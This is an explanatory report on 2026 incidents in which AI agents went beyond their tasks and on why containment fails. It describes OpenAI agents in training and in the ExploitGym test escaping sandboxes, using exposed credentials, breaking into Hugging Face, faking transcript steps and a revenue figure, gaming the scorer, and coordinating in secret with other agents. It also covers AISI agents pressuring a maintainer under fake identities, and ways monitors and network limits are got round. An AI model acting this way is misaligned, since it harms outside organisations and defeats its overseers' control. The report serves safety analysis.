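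Someone also has to set the permissions, and many agent owners are not programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests an approach that doesn't require them to know the technical names of tools. Participants set one standing rule for each kind of consequence, such as spending money, sending messages, deleting things or reading private information. Most people can say whether they want an agent to delete things without asking, but they would find it harder to say which of forty tools can delete things.

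## Routine training tasks that led agents to unauthorised access

In May 2026, several agents that OpenAI was training tried to get past the barriers around them when they could not finish their tasks by permitted means. The tasks were ordinary, such as completing a spreadsheet. OpenAI describes these cases in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, about six weeks after its agents entered Hugging Face's systems during a security test.

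### A spreadsheet, a protein file, a timestamp and a software library

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to reach the internet by attacking an internal service that supplied agents with software packages, one of the few systems available to it. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the service. The spreadsheet experiment by Slocum and colleagues puts models in much the same position.

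On 12 May, an agent in a different run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent working elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the package service asking for an upload. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the service, so the agent didn't have to break in. But each run had its own isolated environment, and the note was an attempt to contact an agent in another one. Other agents found notes of this kind the next day and began to add their own.

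Also on 13 May, another agent in the same training experiment, this one with controlled web access, needed the same protein file. When its searches failed, it guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and looked for the file on that company's platform. To do so, it used a Hugging Face user's login token (a string of characters that works like a password), which was already exposed online. The exposure did not give the agent permission to use the token. This happened two months before the July intrusion.

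By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through a flaw in the package service, partly by using information in the notes. The same day, agents in an unrelated workload used six exposed tokens to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this second episode with the July intrusion. An internal team noticed some of the notes and the forbidden internet access around this time, and OpenAI now concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

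When OpenAI went back through its training records, it found other cases. One agent had to publish a post showing a particular date and time on a practice social media site, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine it was running on, discovered that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. Least privilege would have prevented this, since writing a post doesn't require administrator rights.

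Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. A flaw in the set-up let it into the place where the library was stored, and it copied the original into its submission. Unlike the agents with the spreadsheet and the post, this one could have made progress honestly, but copying was easier.

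OpenAI reports that the model received a positive reward for both the post and the copied library, but mentions no reward for the spreadsheet or the protein file.

### From one rewarded shortcut to a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, and its choices vary between attempts. Suppose the agent goes beyond the interface and tries to take control of the machine in 1% of its attempts at the timestamp task, and half of these attempts work. A grading program awards 1 point if the finished post shows the right time, and doesn't check how the time got there. Every attempt that stays within the interface scores 0, because the task has no permitted solution.

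Training then makes the model more likely to repeat its choices from high-scoring attempts. The score is the only measure of quality in training, so training reinforces the out-of-scope steps along with the legitimate ones. In the next round, the model takes the shortcut more often, which produces more rewarded examples to learn from.

This can build up quickly. In a simplified calculation with invented numbers, the odds of taking the shortcut start at 1 to 99, and each round of training multiplies them by 1.5.

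| Rounds of training | Attempts that use the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

A developer who sampled a few dozen attempts early on might see no shortcuts. How quickly the shortcut becomes more common depends on how much higher attempts that use it score, on average, than attempts that don't. If the shortcut never worked, there would be no gap in scores and training would not favour it. Credit for an honest report of failure would narrow the gap, as in the calculation about the blocked task, but here the comparison happens through training, and the model need not calculate anything.

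A habit can also spread to other tasks, because one model handles all of them. Rewarding the agent that changed the timestamp may strengthen a general tendency to explore the surrounding system whenever the given tools fall short. That would help explain why an agent attacked the package service during a spreadsheet task, even if such behaviour had never been rewarded on spreadsheet tasks. OpenAI offers a similar explanation for the notes. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit over to settings where the tool was switched off. Training then reinforced their improvised way of working together.

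Developers can't simply punish every unexpected method. OpenAI points out that people often want a capable agent to find hidden efficiencies, which makes it hard to decide which methods to penalise during training. Developers also can't easily remove every impossible task. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but its training runs are so large, and small breakdowns so common, that it can't guarantee that each task can be solved as intended.

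### What the training records can't prove

After the July intrusion, OpenAI reviewed its models' written reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and test runs. In one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion, agents probed systems outside their bounds more often as training went on. They did this especially often when a tool or internet connection they expected was missing or broken. Cheating in general also increased, though most of it involved finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply.

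The rise in probing is consistent with rewards having created the habit, and OpenAI can identify those rewards in the cases of the post and the library. But models also become more capable and more persistent during training, and either change could increase probing without any reward for it. Separating these causes would require repeating the training without the rewarded shortcuts and comparing the two models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, says such experiments would help an investigation. METR would also like outside researchers to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

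OpenAI's search of its records may have missed some cases. Reasoning text can be incomplete, and a search designed around known failures may miss unfamiliar ones, although OpenAI says hindsight made the search better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in July. The earliest known file that an agent wrote to the package service dates from 20 April, nearly three weeks before the spreadsheet case, but the first instance could be earlier. OpenAI also looked most closely at the training of a model that had already caused a serious incident. Without the same measurements for models that caused no incident, it's hard to say whether the increase in probing was unusual.

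OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. A separate independent review of the models' behaviour excluded both the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out this review without pay. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total and concentrated on 7 to 13 July.

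### Agents looking for public statistics

Other agents left traces that outsiders could examine. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of a free web security service's public records. The search found tens of thousands of requests that AI agents had apparently sent through the service to get round access restrictions. In three cases, the agents had tried to break into a public data provider after ordinary retrieval failed. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), published a week later by the same group, led by the research lab Transluce, describes two more attempts. The table lists all five attempts, with some details from Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* (2026).

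| Site and date in 2026 | What the agents apparently wanted | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library, 25–26 May | A photograph | Attempts failed |
| Data USA, 28 May | US education data | Attempts failed |
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | Attempts apparently failed |
| US Department of Education, 17 June | School statistics | Attempt failed |
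| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, 20–21 June | Data on medicines | Break-in attempts failed, but agents obtained a public file from a test server |

Few of the requests were break-in attempts. Of the 899 requests to the Canadian archive, 13 were attempts to find a weakness. The US Department of Education's site received more than 200,000 requests, and Cable and colleagues describe one rudimentary attack among them. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

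The requests to the Department of Education also indicate the task unusually clearly. They match a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four southern states from DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", and nearly all of these contained the codes needed to answer that question. This is good evidence that the agents were working on a search problem and that nobody had set them a hacking task, although Cable and colleagues did not have the agents' instructions or reasoning.

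Agents also used aggressive methods short of hacking on sites belonging to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and several states, sometimes breaking the sites' explicit rules. The researchers found no case in these records where agents obtained non-public information. On 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had notified dozens of outside organisations about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* (2026) quotes a company statement that those notified included governments and universities partly because research tasks often direct models to authoritative public sources.

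Cable and colleagues link the Data USA and Australian attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own, but they don't confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. Willison says the agents in the confirmed group were working on some sort of web research test and spent weeks trading thousands of messages on public wikis.

Whether the agents gained unauthorised access in the Australian case may depend on what "access" means. A firewall blocked them at the institute's main site, and according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026), they fetched the file from a server used to test the site before release. The institute's statement, reproduced in *LLM WikiLeaks* (2026), reports no evidence of unauthorised access or of access to anything that wasn't already public. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026),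 in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, report successful access to test servers during the wider activity. These accounts can both be true if one is about whether the information was secret and the other is about whether the agents were meant to use the servers. Majid and colleagues, who worked from public data for 48 hours, add that some records are missing, so public evidence neither shows nor rules out that agents reached sensitive data.

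The earliest clear case Cable and colleagues found dates from 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried more elaborate methods as each simpler one failed. Less certain traces go back to November 2025. They say this history is consistent with agents having learned the behaviour during training, but does not prove that they did. The methods became more forceful over those months, but a newer model or a harder set of questions could also have caused this.

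Exame's *O ChatGPT pode hacker governos?* (2026) summarises another case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent couldn't find the revenue of a US county. Without permission, it used a password it had found exposed online. When that didn't help, it made up a figure and presented it as real.

Agents can escalate like this outside a developer's training environment. In a test run in *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 had to summarise a data file, but the website kept returning a "too many requests" error. Instead of waiting or telling the user, the agent searched for other copies, probed the site for related pages, found someone's contact details and wrote a message asking for access. It never got the file. The researchers chose the obstacle, so they know that the episode began with a routine error message.

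### The Medicare statistics portal

The most serious known result of an ordinary research task came on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to the government's account, reported by Mint, the model was being trained to do public medicine research online. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said it had reached both public and non-public files. Officials stressed that the portal holds statistics on Medicare and medicines but no individual medical records, and that Medicare's underlying systems remained secure.

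This case involved access to non-public files, unlike the attempt on the health institute's site two days later. The action was clearly out of scope, because a request to research public information does not authorise opening an agency's non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia about the incident on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, and the government has begun an investigation.

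When Wang and colleagues replicated this incident, models from several companies also entered the restricted area. OpenAI's particular training is probably not necessary for this kind of intrusion, then, though the replication can't show the original agent's reasoning.

### Forty-four incidents inside AI companies

METR had been collecting similar cases before most of these became public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes or gained permissions they had not been given. Others invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

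The report shows that the problem extends beyond one company's faulty training set-up. "Deliberately" here refers only to what the agents' behaviour was directed at. The 44 cases also vary a great deal. An agent that fabricates a result may harm only the person who relies on it, while one that escapes from a sandbox may affect people who have nothing to do with the task.

A volunteer's post from October 2026, listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, describes models from three other developers (MiniMax, xAI and the maker of GLM) trying to get past registration and bot checks during public test runs, including at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The post doesn't establish that any of the models succeeded.

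### Why these cases don't give a rate

Like other case reports, these leave out most of the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the incident rate can't be calculated from them. METR's 44 incidents would mean a rate of one in 1,000 if they came from 44,000 agent runs, but one in a million if they came from 44 million.

The number of failures depends on how they are counted. The 200,000 requests to the Department of Education could be one incident, because they apparently served one question, or many, if each agent's run counts separately. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies criminological theories to 18 incidents and counts a departure by one agent or by a coordinated group as a single incident. This rule is sensible for comparing causes, but it would count one agent's forbidden login the same as a campaign by hundreds of agents.

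The number of known cases also grows as people search more. After Reuters reported in early September that agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test, volunteers kept finding more sites with similar activity, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The true number is therefore probably higher. Known cases also overrepresent agents that leave public traces and companies that disclose their failures, so a company with no reported incidents may have safer agents or may have looked less.

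Lemieux and Abouzeid call for records of agents that did not go wrong, and for comparisons between solvable and unsolvable tasks under the same safeguards. They argue that companies would have to report how much opportunity agents had to go wrong, as well as what the agents did, before anyone could estimate how often they go wrong. OpenAI's measurements of probing come closer to this than any list of incidents, because they give a rate across many attempts. But they cover part of one training run, in which some tasks were impossible, and the proportion of blocked tasks in an office may be quite different.

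## Security tests in which agents reached real companies

Unlike the agents OpenAI was training in May 2026, which had ordinary tasks, agents in security tests are asked to hack, but only a practice target. In tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents went on to act against real organisations.

### ExploitGym without the usual safeguards

OpenAI's agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to turn the weakness into a working attack and prove it worked by retrieving a secret piece of text, called a "flag", from the target. Developers run such tests before releasing a model so they know what protection the release will need.

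To measure the full capabilities of its models, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for high-risk hacking. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI relied on isolation in place of these safeguards. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access and got its software from an internal package service, which agents had used in May to leave one another notes.

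Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the outside review by METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of that training took place while agents were already using the package service to exchange messages and reach the internet.

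### The warnings of 27 June and 5 July

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test. They saw that agents were exchanging messages through the service and using it to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

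By 4 July, the agents had generated so much traffic that the service failed. Staff investigated on 5 July, discovered the takeover and shut the service down. OpenAI paused some tests, closed the flaw, reported it to the software's maker and started a fresh copy of the service, which erased the agents' messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

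OpenAI had repaired a fault in its software, but the conditions that led agents to look for faults remained. The agents still shared one service, many still had tasks they couldn't solve, and the research model had learned in training to probe its surroundings.

### From a request for help to an intrusion

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that the weakness in its task could not give it the flag. It had noticed other agents using the package service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

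The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive that check. OpenAI had not set one up, and an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

An agent with a large remaining budget took over much of the coordination and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to it. The agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, but these worked unevenly. One agent proposed a high-stakes action, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

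The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package service. On 10 July, one agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and on 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's live systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack. When it began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined.

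The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took login details for its internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also changed some private source code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. During the intrusion, they took over a computing environment that an unrelated customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base.

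Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

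On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring alerted staff to a separate problem, in which agents had broken into more of the company's research systems. Some of these agents were built on another unreleased model and used material that the earlier agents had left behind. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of these during its own response. OpenAI then stopped the ExploitGym runs and disclosed its role the following day.

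By then, a week had passed since Hugging Face ended the attack. OpenAI might have taken even longer if its agents had not then attacked OpenAI itself. The blogger thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, complains that the big AI laboratories left models "entirely unsupervised for extended periods" with lowered safeguards. This slightly overstates OpenAI's lack of supervision, since its staff looked into an alert on 27 June. They had evidence of the problem two weeks before the attack and let the run continue.

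### The part played by unsolved tasks

OpenAI later found that, for 198 of the 898 tasks, no model had ever produced a correct answer. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This fits the calculation about the blocked task, in which an agent gains most from going out of scope when honest work scores nothing.

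Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Time and difficulty are hard to separate because agents take longer on hard tasks.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the intended weakness, but OpenAI's models had left only 22% unsolved. Both figures could be right if agents solved some targets by other methods, since OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. In that case, earlier ExploitGym scores would also include some reward hacking.

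An impossible task helps explain why agents looked for another way to pass, but not why they were willing to go through another company's systems.

### Instructions, scores and other agents

After OpenAI's disclosure, some security experts, including Alan Woodward and Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, said that the model had simply done what it was asked. On this reading, OpenAI had asked the model to hack, so the fault lay in the request.

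The agents' instructions don't support this. Under them, an agent had to attack its target only through one particular weakness, and would fail if it used another approach. Breaking into Hugging Face involved a different target and different weaknesses. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

More plausibly, the agents pursued the score at the expense of the instructions. OpenAI takes this view, calls the behaviour reward hacking, and says the agents were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the agents' wish to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution, and they hoped to find information about the scorer in Hugging Face's systems.

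To examine the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and note every reason each agent gave.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
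| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two accounts overlap, because most agents gave both reasons. When limited to one main reason per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. Pursuing either aim would help an agent's score. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or login details fit the theory of instrumental goals, since infrastructure and login details are useful for many purposes.

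Wanting a high score is a weaker explanation for how much the agents helped one another. They shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs so that others could learn more about the scoring. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this while it still had a good chance of passing.

Many of these volunteers, however, thought they had little to lose, because they had little budget left or expected the scorer to disqualify them for having seen the flag too early. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent had invented one of these experiments but cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer, because the experiment might have made it fail.

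Training may explain much of the cooperation, as well as the notes that agents left in May. Agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

None of these motives involves a wish to harm Hugging Face. The main coordinating agent on the board had hoped the company's systems were connected to the ExploitGym targets. When the agents it had assigned found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its transcript ends soon after.

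### Agents that objected

The agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack exceeded the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues looked for agents that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and found none. They searched only 10 to 30 transcripts, but the result counts against the idea that the agents were confused. Unclear instructions explain much less here than in Google DeepMind's experiment, where they explain much of the resistance to shutdown.

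A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risks, but went on using stolen login details. A third had gained access to an email account and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset for permission to use it. It consulted the other agents first, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access.

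The agents refused to send a polite email even while they were breaking into a system. Similarly, the models in the spreadsheet experiment expressed concern about making up results but hardly mentioned hacking. Training may have produced strong objections to particular acts, such as deceiving a person, without producing a general rule against going beyond the task.

No agent told a human about the problem. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to report. Others raised the problem on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

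### What the reasoning text can show

If an agent writes that an action is out of scope and then takes it, the text is good evidence that the agent had the relevant information. The agents' written reasoning is probably fairly candid in this case, because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning and the agents made no visible effort to disguise it, even while they looked for ways to fake the record of their actions.

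However, the text can't prove that a stated reason caused the action. The model might have done the same thing after writing something else, or nothing at all. Wijk and colleagues found frequent reasoning about deceiving the automated scorer and very little about deceiving people. This may mean that the agents weren't trying to deceive people, or only that they didn't write about it. The reviewers couldn't settle such questions with controlled experiments on the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

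The record of the agents' actions isn't completely reliable either. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained a step that the agent had faked. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This conflicts with the investigators' finding unless their transcripts came from a different set of records.

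Most of the transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, but they had no better option in the time available. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. They saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they can't rule it out.

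OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. They say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that, while editing, they considered that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

The agents in the transcripts produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board, so the scale of the incident and the order of events are well supported. The agents' motives are less certain. The transcripts also cover only agents that used the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were no more than 6% of them, and most of what Wijk and colleagues report about reasoning doesn't apply to the rest.

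### Tests with an open internet connection

Unlike OpenAI, which tried to keep its agents off the internet, AISI deliberately gave its agents access, so they didn't have to escape to reach it. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out, among other things, whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks.

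Between 25 and 28 July, agents assigned to solve a security challenge acted against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Judging whether Mythos 5 is more prone to such behaviour also requires knowing how many runs each model had.

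In the most serious case, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents created fake online identities to pressure the person who maintains the project. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had not anticipated behaviour this severe. The attempts failed, and AISI says, in a passage Willison quotes, that it knows of no real-world harm.

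AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed. According to Out-Law's summary, one was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, so it is less clear than in OpenAI's case that the agents broke an instruction. But a request to solve a security challenge doesn't authorise an agent to pressure a stranger under a false name, and few people would think to prohibit that explicitly. The agents may also have thought the people they targeted were part of the exercise.

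AISI's own staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily. The institute then ended the tests. The activity had begun on 25 July, so the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests because the tests were misconfigured. The earliest of these tests was in April. According to the news agency Anadolu, a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. AISI's tests, by contrast, ended without known harm.

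The comparison suggests that isolation was useful even though it failed. OpenAI's agents had to get past several barriers before they could reach anyone else, and their attempts triggered warnings on 27 June and 5 July. Staff could have prevented the attack by acting on these warnings. When agents have open internet access, their first out-of-scope action can affect a stranger. Testers then depend on noticing it quickly and on having clearly told the agents the limits of the exercise.

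### From these tests to ordinary use

OpenAI argues that its products would have behaved differently. After the incident, it measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the standing instructions and surrounding software from its products cut this rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

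The company made these measurements of its own products, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess the results. They do think the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave a risk worth worrying about. If 5% of runs went wrong without the product safeguards, 500 in every million would still go wrong with them.

The test also differed from ordinary work, such as filling in a spreadsheet for a small firm, in other ways that make it a poor guide to how often such work goes wrong. The task was hacking, so the agents were already looking for weaknesses. Some had much larger budgets than any customer can buy. Many shared one service, so one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others.

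The filters would have blocked some of the agents' actions, but removing them did not cause the agents to try to pass an impossible test or help one another cheat. The cases from May suggest that such tendencies come from training, since they appeared during routine tasks. The tests are therefore most informative about what these models do when their task is blocked and nothing outside the model stops them. This happens in AI companies' own research, which OpenAI acknowledges often runs without the safeguards in its products. It can also happen when a customer gives an agent wide permissions and turns off confirmation.

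Developers sometimes test "helpful-only" models, which they train to comply with almost any request, without the normal safety training. If the models in this incident had been helpful-only, it would reveal little about the models people use. Wijk and colleagues understand that the research model was not helpful-only, although OpenAI removed some details of its training from their report. GPT-5.6 Sol was not helpful-only either. Only a small share of the attackers ran on it, but its training didn't stop them from joining in.

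## How containment works and why it fails

Computer scientists were trying to confine untrusted programs long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking its user's data. For example, a tax program written by a stranger and run on a customer's private financial records could write the data to a file that the stranger can read, hide it in the bill for its services, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can detect. Lampson called this last kind of leak, which uses something never intended to carry information, a *covert channel*.

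The surest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Few useful programs can work that way, so Lampson also allowed a confined program to call programs that are either trustworthy or confined themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service that was neither trustworthy nor confined.

### The AI in a box

From the 1990s, writers applied the same idea to machines far more intelligent than people. An *AI box* would be an isolated computer running an AI that could communicate only through a narrow channel, such as written answers to questions. In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that this could work. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt to the prisoner like years, he argued, the prisoner could surely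 think of helpful advice that would lead the captors to open the door.

In the early 2000s, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a contained AI in text conversations with volunteers who had resolved not to release it, and he persuaded some of them to let him out. He never published the conversations, and a few role-playing games between people prove little about machines. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, concluded that an AI that only answers questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be dangerous.

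These writers mostly worried that a superintelligent AI would outwit the people containing it. OpenAI's agents instead used flaws in ordinary software, without having to persuade anyone. Staff who had seen earlier warnings had let the tests continue.

### What each layer can't do

Companies now surround agents with several barriers, in the hope that one will stop what another misses.

An isolated machine keeps an agent's mistakes away from anything valuable. If the agent wipes the disk in its sandbox, the operator deletes the sandbox and starts another. But the software that creates the isolation can have flaws. OpenAI reports that on 9 July two agents independently took full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. Isolation also doesn't prevent mistakes made through tools designed to act outside the sandbox. For example, an agent with an email account can send the wrong message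 even if its machine is secure.

Network limits restrict which other systems the agent can contact. In July, OpenAI's controls blocked one of these two agents when it tried to reach the internet directly, but the agent then went through the package service, which the rules allowed it to use. A rule about destinations doesn't distinguish between an agent fetching software and one planning an intrusion.

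Separate credentials apply the principle of least privilege to accounts. Each agent has its own login, which expires soon and opens only what the task needs. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one login for the package service, so staff couldn't cancel one agent's access without cancelling it for all the agents using that login. Even a company that manages its own logins well is still exposed to other people's carelessness. For example, on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset.

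Monitoring can reveal that another barrier has failed, but only where it is running. OpenAI had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on the tests that led to the intrusion. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe another case at OpenAI in which agents had written themselves instructions to conceal mistakes. A monitor that covered 20% of the samples took six weeks to detect this behavior. Hugging Face's security system connected the early signs of the July attack but didn't rate the alert as serious enough to page the on-call team.

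Monitoring of this kind also depends on models writing down what they are doing. In experiments that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite, researchers penalised models for writing about bad intentions, and the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing about it. A developer therefore has good reason not to use the monitor's findings to reward or penalise models during training.

Finally, someone must understand what the alert means, have the authority to stop the run and act in time. The on-call staff who saw the agents' messages on 27 June let the run continue. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the rules were unclear in the summer.

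### Indirect access

An agent has *indirect access* to something when it can't reach it directly but can use another system that can. Suppose an office agent has no internet connection but can add appointments to a shared calendar. If the calendar emails every guest, the agent can send text to anyone whose address it enters. Someone who reviewed the agent's permissions and the calendar's settings separately might see nothing wrong with either.

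OpenAI's package service had the same weakness. The company set it up partly as a safety measure, so that agents could install software without contacting public websites themselves. The service needed its own internet access, and agents found flaws that let them use that access for other purposes. Because many agents could write to the service, it also connected agents that were meant to work alone.

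A similar failure occurred on 20 September, after OpenAI had begun tightening its network rules. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), an agent was asked to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool returned nothing useful, and its attempts to contact search engines directly failed. It then found a misconfigured network service that passed requests to the internet, and used it to question a public chatbot.

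OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026), a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) advises testers to find such routes in advance by mapping every component an agent can reach, including shared caches and logging systems. This follows from Lampson's rule, since each component may lead to others. Mapping takes a lot of work, and the map becomes outdated whenever someone changes a setting.

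### When layers fail together

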